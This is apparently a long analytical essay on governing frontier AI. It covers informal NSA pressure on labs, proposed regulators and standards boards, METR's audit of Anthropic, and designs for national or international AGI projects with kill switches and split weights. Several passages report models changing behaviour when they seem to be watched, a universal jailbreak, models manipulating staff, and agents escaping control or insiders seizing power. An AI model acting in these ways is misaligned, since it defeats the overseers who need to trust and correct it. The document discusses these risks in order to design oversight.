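The companies were constrained even though the scheme was voluntary. While officials were drafting the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the companies cooperated because they expected to fare worse if they resisted. Their customers, including hospitals and banks, learned that the government could shut off a supplier without published criteria or a set process for restoring service.

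De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle but objects to the discretion officials have over it. She wants them to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, give written reasons for a restriction and allow an appeal. When the time limit for a review runs out, she thinks the company should be free to release the model unless the government can cite a specific legal power to stop it. The tests could stay classified, as they have under export controls on encryption, where companies knew the regulated key lengths but not the government's methods.

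Informal pressure can extend to research that no company has proposed to release. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had reportedly made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The Financial Times separately reported that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies had prompted an NSA warning about encryption.

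In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had told the government about weaknesses they had found but did not consider an immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So it remains unclear exactly what the agency asked for and how far the companies complied.

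If the Times is right, the request reached further into the companies than any of the three formal arrangements, because it applied to research, before there was a product. It was also quick, and there was good reason to keep it secret, since publishing a weakness in encryption helps attackers before anyone can fix it. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the pressure to "a secret regulatory regime". No court or legislature had set its limits. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it collects intelligence by breaking codes and may want to learn of a weakness well before the people who would fix it.

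### A federal agency or a standards board

American politicians have proposed several formal bodies to replace these arrangements. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, compares three of them in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, wants an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury favours a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The new body would report to a Treasury official.

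An agency could have legal powers that no auditor has, including powers to demand documents and order a halt. It can also develop expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the model's safeguards on almost any request), and published the result. De Mooy reports that in June the administration told the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments.

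Gadinis objects that the president would control any such agency. On Gadinis's reading, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in effect put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the White House. A president could dismiss a regulator who delayed a favoured company's model, or who refused to delay a rival's. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Supporters of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian agency, where Congress and the public could see and question it. That would address the secrecy of an NSA-led process, but the president could presumably still dismiss the agency's head.

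Gadinis would instead copy financial accounting, with an independent board writing a standard for frontier developers and outside auditors checking that each company meets it. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973 and controlled it for more than 25 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the profession gave up control. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had to drop their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

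AI companies publish safety frameworks and a "system card" describing each model's limits and test results. Microsoft's internal review has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019. But Gadinis argues that companies can't provide independent confirmation that they followed their own procedures. California has registered inspectors, but nobody has written the standard they should inspect against. The White House Accord requires the leading companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and those auditors also lack a standard.

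A standards board would be harder for a president to control because the president would not appoint its members, but it could not halt anything itself. In the United States, the SEC made accounting standards binding, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss its commissioners. A hostile White House could leave the AI standard unchanged but stop enforcing it. A statute could address this by automatically barring a company that failed an audit from releasing a model or expanding its internal use, with courts enforcing the bar, but a deadlocked Congress would have to pass it.

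Time is also a problem. Accounting took 28 years to move from a professional committee to an independent board, even though it began with an agreed subject, the company's money. AI safety has no comparable unit of measurement.

Either body could also come to serve the industry it oversees. Gadinis notes approvingly that the EU AI Act largely copied the system the companies had built for themselves, but a critic could read the same history as companies writing their own rules in advance. Nolan reports that smaller developers fear the federal framework will favour the few firms that helped shape it, because customers may prefer models that appear to have government approval. De Mooy adds that about 100 organisations get early access to the strongest models and that nobody has published how they were chosen. People are also moving between companies and the groups that advise on regulating them.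 Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, so government can gain expertise this way too.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what outside auditing can achieve without legal powers. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied its own forecasts and data on training, computing power, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

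METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, although it has proposed to publish figures on that split. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on records and interviews, mostly from Anthropic.

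Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

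The difference between 1.3 and 3 is larger than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this project, sets out why. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation, and AI research speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress, then making overall progress *k* times as fast requires algorithmic progress to run

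1 + (*k* − 1)/*s*

times as fast. For a doubling, with *s* between one half and two thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times, which matches Cotra's estimate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of that number. Allowing for some doubt about AI's share, Cotra arrives at 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 once the easy discoveries have gone.

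If *s* is one half and AI causes all of the acceleration, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that AI makes researchers about 2.6 times as productive, which would fit a company with very good tools. The high figure of 3 implies 25 times, which would fit a company where AI already does most of the intellectual work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

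Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely and had negotiated the right to disclose when they depended on something redacted, so readers at least know which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see.

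Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would help every rival and could speed up the race. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that his own conclusions largely agreed with METR's. But the same reason applies to almost any good evidence about acceleration, so the public sees the least evidence on the subject where it most needs an independent view. In METR's earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions withheld little that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report itself noted. That study was about AI agents escaping control inside the companies, which is less of a trade secret.

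METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to the published version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, which outlets such as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

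The wording mattered because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published both documents on 5 November. That week Anthropic's share prospectus still warned only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on forecasts, so METR's review may not have prompted the announcement. Even so, the public version of the August report was misleading by omission, and only an outsider with access to the private version could have pointed that out.

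### Who pays auditors, and how long their methods last

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data. Donors fund METR, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This arrangement avoids the best-known weakness of financial auditing, which is that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. In response, Congress barred auditors in 2002 from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

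A donor-funded evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect what companies show it in future. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them, and an accountancy firm with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at will. In an earlier notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

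In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that evaluators should hold no equity in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access should help them learn what the documents leave out. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless as none if an auditor cannot talk to people. But Chiodo also warns that auditors who join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. Bank supervisors also sometimes work inside the banks they oversee,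 but the banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot make them leave.

Expertise is also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone with the expertise of each role on the development team, because nobody else can judge that role's work. METR has worked with five of the largest AI developers while also assisting the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. If METR misses something, those companies and regulators may miss it too. An evaluator that holds so many companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, but believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

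Auditors' methods go out of date quickly. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated: the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. In August the research group Transluce reported that models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be, and that they tended to be slightly more cautious with AI company employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it has no cue that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples won't reveal a new problem before it happens.

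Even a good audit can arrive late. METR's review of the July models appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles in about that time. The assessment of Anthropic's acceleration appeared a week after the work ended, but only because the evaluators were already inside the company.

Supporters of auditing can answer that much of an auditor's work does not depend on the latest test. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, reported its incidents and told the public what it told its board. The comparison of the two August reports was a check of this kind. A law could also fix the dependence on goodwill by giving auditors a right of access, paying them from a levy on all developers and letting a public body assign them to companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already had the authority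 to request an outside review of the August report, but had not used it when Mowshowitz examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Congress may not need a new law to see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should read METR's full report. Legislators could examine the evidence without revealing it to rival developers if they kept it secret and had staff who could understand it.

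## A single AGI project run by governments

A government that ran the AGI project itself would direct the researchers and control the chips, so it would not have to ask a company for evidence. It would also decide when to train a model, when to use it and when to stop. Some supporters want one country, almost always the United States, to run the project, while others want a group of allies to share it. Nobody has publicly started a project of either kind, so the arguments are about proposed designs and a few precedents.

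### The case for an American project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission means systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

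All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on 32 recommendations at once. These two steps cover only money and materials, and the commission did not say who would run the programme or who could stop it. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The comparison still caught on, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

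Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument earlier in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. His main argument is about security. He expects Chinese spies to try to steal the weights of any model that approaches superintelligence, and he doubts that a private company could stop them. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, and only a government can provide some of this. If the weights leaked, the developer's safety precautions would do little good, because the thief would not have to follow them.

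Aschenbrenner also objects to a chief executive commanding what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He writes that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for much longer. He also thinks a single project with a clear lead could slow down when necessary, for example by delaying its next training run by three months if a safety test gave an ambiguous result, while competing companies would each be afraid to wait. He expects regulation to be too slow for a period when the situation changes every week.

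The security argument has some independent support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that developers may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. But a government could help without taking over, by vetting staff and guarding buildings at private AI companies as it already does at weapons makers. Merging the companies would leave one perimeter to defend instead of several, but a spy who got through it would have access to all the project's secrets.

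Aschenbrenner admires the nuclear chain of command, but Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which weakens the argument about command. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. A project that copied the American system would still put one person in control, a president instead of a chief executive. Aschenbrenner does want some checks, with Congress involved from the start and the Senate confirming key officials, to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

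Aschenbrenner also acknowledges that governments can run such a project badly. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort to build a bomb didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government AGI project would be competent, but he considers startups a worse bet.

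His main claim is a forecast that alarm would spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027 and that a government project would be under way by 2028 at the latest. The White House Accord and the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research suggest that the alarm has spread. The companies have not merged, but it is too early to tell whether that part of the forecast is right.

### Contracts or confiscation

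Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture in which the AI and cloud companies work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He doesn't expect the state to buy or seize the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it drew on its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

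The president may already have much of the legal power needed. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president could use it to claim most of the country's advanced chips, which would in effect ban large training runs anywhere else. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

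Ackerman (2026) also argues for nationalisation, but from the left. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* calls on Americans to expropriate the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so outright confiscation would be hard to defend in court. Ackerman's complaint also applies to Aschenbrenner's joint venture, which would bring the companies and the security agencies much closer together. Distrust of the companies need not lead to a state project. Senator Sanders would pair his proposed AI agency with a ban on building superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

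### A design for a centralised project

Aschenbrenner complains that hardly anyone has worked out how a government project should be organised. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to do so, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. She asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

Her design gives the most power to a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would let the board approve or refuse the training of a model at a new scale, and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Technical teams would stop at fixed checkpoints: before and after the main training, before internal use, and before giving a model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint they would present a safety case (a structured argument,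 backed by evidence, that the next step is safe) and could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Nuclear regulators similarly require designers to show that a reactor would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had far less influence. Four physicists advised the committee that advised the president, and nobody had to follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse would rather copy the appointment process for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate confirms them. But she wrote before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and a president who wanted faster progress could now probably fire the members of a board that had rejected a safety case.

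Any member of the technical staff could ask a designated colleague to halt a training run immediately. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its production-line workers a similar power, with a cord that any of them can pull. A saboteur could abuse the rule, but only until a senior colleague reviewed the halt. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same designated person. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch.

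The project would also have an audit team, perhaps under its own inspector general, to check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. It would have no say in how to respond, so that the wish to continue would not influence its estimates. A geopolitics division would track other countries' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating it from the people building AGI, who would have a motive to exaggerate the threat from rivals. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less careful.

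The geopolitics division would also prepare for five crises: an American halt, a threat of war over the project, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. For the last of these, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests only an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These might work against rogue engineers, but the president can control both, so they would do little if the president were part of the plot. She treats the wider problem of concentration of power as out of scope.

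For the stage when AI does most of the research, the board would set firm limits on how much authority people may hand to AI systems and how much those systems may speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if research ran 30 times as fast, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

The speed limit would be difficult to enforce. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was so uncertain that a project limited to a twofold speed-up could not have used the estimate to tell whether it had exceeded the limit. Limits on authority are easier to check, because a log can record whether a person approved a training run before it started.

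Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would delay AGI, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's. A single project could at least apply one set of limits without falling behind a less careful American company. But the USCC wants a programme that races to build AGI, and after funding one, Congress might not tolerate a board that kept stopping it.

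### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes that several democracies build AGI together. He sets out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and names it after Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. He uses a stricter definition of AGI than most: systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

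Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an AGI project would bring most of the benefits of an international one, with less bureaucracy, if the United States ran it from day to day and its allies had a say in only a few important decisions. Who has a say matters because the first AGI project might turn into a de facto world government if AI progress became fast enough. MacAskill expects partners who fear one another to insist on checks that a single country would not impose on itself. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but he thinks it would be less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council.

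The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmakers depend on their industries. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries, including China, could become ordinary members, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

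Members would receive equity in return for investing, which entitles them to a share of the profits. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to ordinary members.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he wants the project far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold in California's law, without the project's approval. They would also let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

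Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI.

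A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not train frontier models or attack members. It could buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also receive a share of the reserved 10% of the equity, half of which would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.03% of the equity. Any country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

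These terms give poorer countries a reason not to cause trouble but very little power, because only countries that had supplied more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to keep a single country from making all the decisions.

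### What Intelsat did, and how CERN differs

The United States has accepted terms like these before, for the satellite network Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress passed a law in 1962 committing the country to a global satellite system. Two years later the United States signed an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. By 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

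Votes depended on use, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the total vote from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

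The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat because the first agreement was temporary. Its official title in the UK Treaty Series was *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

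MacAskill also copies the temporary arrangement. His draft treaty requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The allies' position improved in the 1970s because everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. But AGI might widen the American lead, which would give the allies less bargaining power at the second negotiation than at the first.

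Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. The laboratory employs its own staff, publishes its results and does no military work. A CERN for AGI would therefore own its machines and do the research itself instead of hiring companies, and it would have no profits to distribute. If it had nine members, the United States would have one vote in nine, which it would almost certainly refuse. Open publication would also give dangerous methods to anyone who could use them. Because AGI would be secret and extremely valuable, it is a poor fit for CERN's model, which suits open research that nobody expects to sell.

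### Who could outvote whom

Most decisions in MacAskill's proposed project need a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52%, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders can block them. These decisions include the goals that developers train into a model, its deployment and the release of its weights.

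Voting shares are harder to work out. If votes are proportional to equity, a two-thirds majority takes 66.7 points, so the United States, with 52, needs 14.7 more. The eight other founders hold 15 in total, which brings the founders to 67. The eight hold 1.9 each on average, so if one voted no, the remaining founders would need votes from ordinary members. All members other than the United States have 48 points in total and cannot pass anything without it.

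Companies that buy equity get no vote, however, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal doesn't say whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of the equity that votes. If *c* is the percentage of equity without a vote, and only voting equity counts, the American share of the votes is

52 / (100 − *c*).

This reaches two-thirds when *c* is 22, and companies could buy up to 23%. The reserved 10% might not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many countries that share in the reserve would not be members.

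| Who votes | US share of voting equity | Extra points the US needs if only voting equity counts | Extra points the US needs if all equity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52.0% | 14.7 of the 48 that others hold | 14.7 of 48 |
| All except the half of the 23% that companies buy | 58.8% | 7.0 of 36.5 | 14.7 of 36.5 |
| All except the 23%, which companies buy entirely | 67.5% | None | 14.7 of 25 |
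| Founders only | 77.6% | None | 14.7 of 15 |

Unsold equity would have the same effect as equity sold to companies. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so it would be near the bottom of the table at the start, when it had to choose a company and decide what goals to give its models. If the reserve had no vote, the United States would either control every major decision or need the support of almost every ally, depending on how the members interpreted one sentence of the treaty.

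The separate count of founders would protect the allies in every row, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so if only voting equity counted and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. MacAskill says many of his details are surely wrong, and restoring the count of founders would easily fix this one. Intelsat's founders avoided the problem by requiring a fixed percentage of votes in addition to the American ones.

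A less obvious gap is that the draft's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. Under the draft, development would follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, so the allies' influence over training would depend on the policy's terms. The draft also does not specify whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project.

### Why the United States might join

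MacAskill offers the United States several incentives, including sharing the cost with allies. He notes that on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Countries in good standing would receive the reserved 10% share without paying. If the investors covered the cost of that share in proportion to their own shares, the United States, with 52%, would pay 52/90 of the total, or about $580 billion. It would also give up 48% of the profits, so cost sharing appeals most to a government that cannot easily raise the money at home.

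A joint project could also recruit foreign researchers who would not help one country dominate the world, and Americans who distrust their own president. The United States would get first access to advanced chips. If it went ahead alone, allies could threaten to withhold the chips or the machines that make them. They could also close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

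The threat over chips is the most serious, because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can yet supply. But much of the allies' strength in chips comes from Taiwan, which the plan leaves out of the founding group. The threat would also lose its force once the United States had enough chips to build AGI.

The satellite precedent is only partly reassuring. The United States chose a multilateral system in the 1960s without much pressure from its allies. It wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for world opinion and to prevent AT&T from building a private monopoly. Civilian satellites were useful to the armed forces, but the military could keep its own classified system. AGI would be much harder to divide into civilian and military systems. The American government had also developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American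 rocket, whereas private companies own almost all of the chips used for AI.

MacAskill argues that the politics would change if leaders came to believe that an intelligence explosion was close. Allies who expected to lose all their power might make threats that seem absurd today. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to share control. President Trump holds that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail, so there is little reason to expect him to give eight foreign leaders a switch.

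### Kill switches and split weights

The allies need the switches and the split weights most if the United States tries to break the agreement. Both would have to work against a government that has half of the data centres on its soil, a large army and, by then, AGI.

An allied kill switch has to work from abroad and be impossible to disconnect, but American engineers could cut the cable or replace the controller. Hastings-Woodhouse's advice to isolate data centres from outside networks makes a remote switch harder to build, because a shutdown signal needs a connection, which a hacker could also use. Each ally could station officials beside a physical switch, but American soldiers could keep them out of the building.

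A lock like Bostrom's would be harder to defeat because cutting the connection would shut the machines down. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's estimate that chips with built-in licensing may take several years to develop and deploy. However, one proposal for programmable controls on chips suggests that a working prototype could be ready after about 18 months of concentrated effort.

The switch could also be too easy to use. If any founder could stop every data centre, one frightened government, or one hacker with a minister's credentials, could halt the whole project. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" shared switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. No single country could then stop the whole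 project, but if the United States owned the chips on its soil, it could keep half of the project's computing power whatever the others did.

To divide the weights, MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is a large number *s*, and hide *s* in a polynomial with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

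Each of the nine founders would receive one point on the curve. Six points determine the polynomial, so any six founders could calculate *f*(0) = *s* and decrypt the weights. The calculation uses modular arithmetic, in which five points fit every possible value of *s* equally well and so reveal nothing about it.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only while they are in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy them. The project would therefore need hardware that could use the weights without revealing them, even to its owner. Researchers at the American contractor would also know how the model was made, and with half of the chips they might train another. The rule also gives the United States no special position. Six of its eight allies could decrypt the weights without American consent, and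 any four founders could block decryption even if all the others needed the model. The United States might object to this more than to losing a vote.

MacAskill calls an international project his tentative favourite among the feasible options, but he worries that such an unusual institution would make worse decisions than well-regulated companies and might concentrate power. In the same notes, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

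The evidence since January 2026 is mixed on his first reason. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up markedly, but a doubling of the pace is far from an explosion. His second reason looks weaker now that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. MacAskill is more confident that somebody should work out the details in advance, because a sudden shock could push leaders to found an international project within months.

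## Slowing or stopping development first

Boards, regulators and government projects would each leave somebody in charge of building superintelligence. Supporters of a halt believe nobody can do that job yet, because there is no safety method for an overseer to require. They want governments to ban superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Others want to slow development rather than stop it, and since September 2026 they have included the heads of the leading AI companies.

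### The case for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued the same year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

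Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model performs well, but nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers or write chosen goals into them. Scher and colleagues argue that developers therefore can't be confident how a model will act in situations unlike its training. They point out that developers still fail at easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tests, and stopping users from getting past the safeguards. If a superintelligent system failed in a similar way, people might not be able to correct it.

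A licensing agency or an international project would know no more than the companies do about what makes a superintelligence safe. A nuclear inspector can reject an unsafe reactor because engineers know what a safe one looks like, but nobody can yet describe a safe superintelligence in enough detail to test for it.

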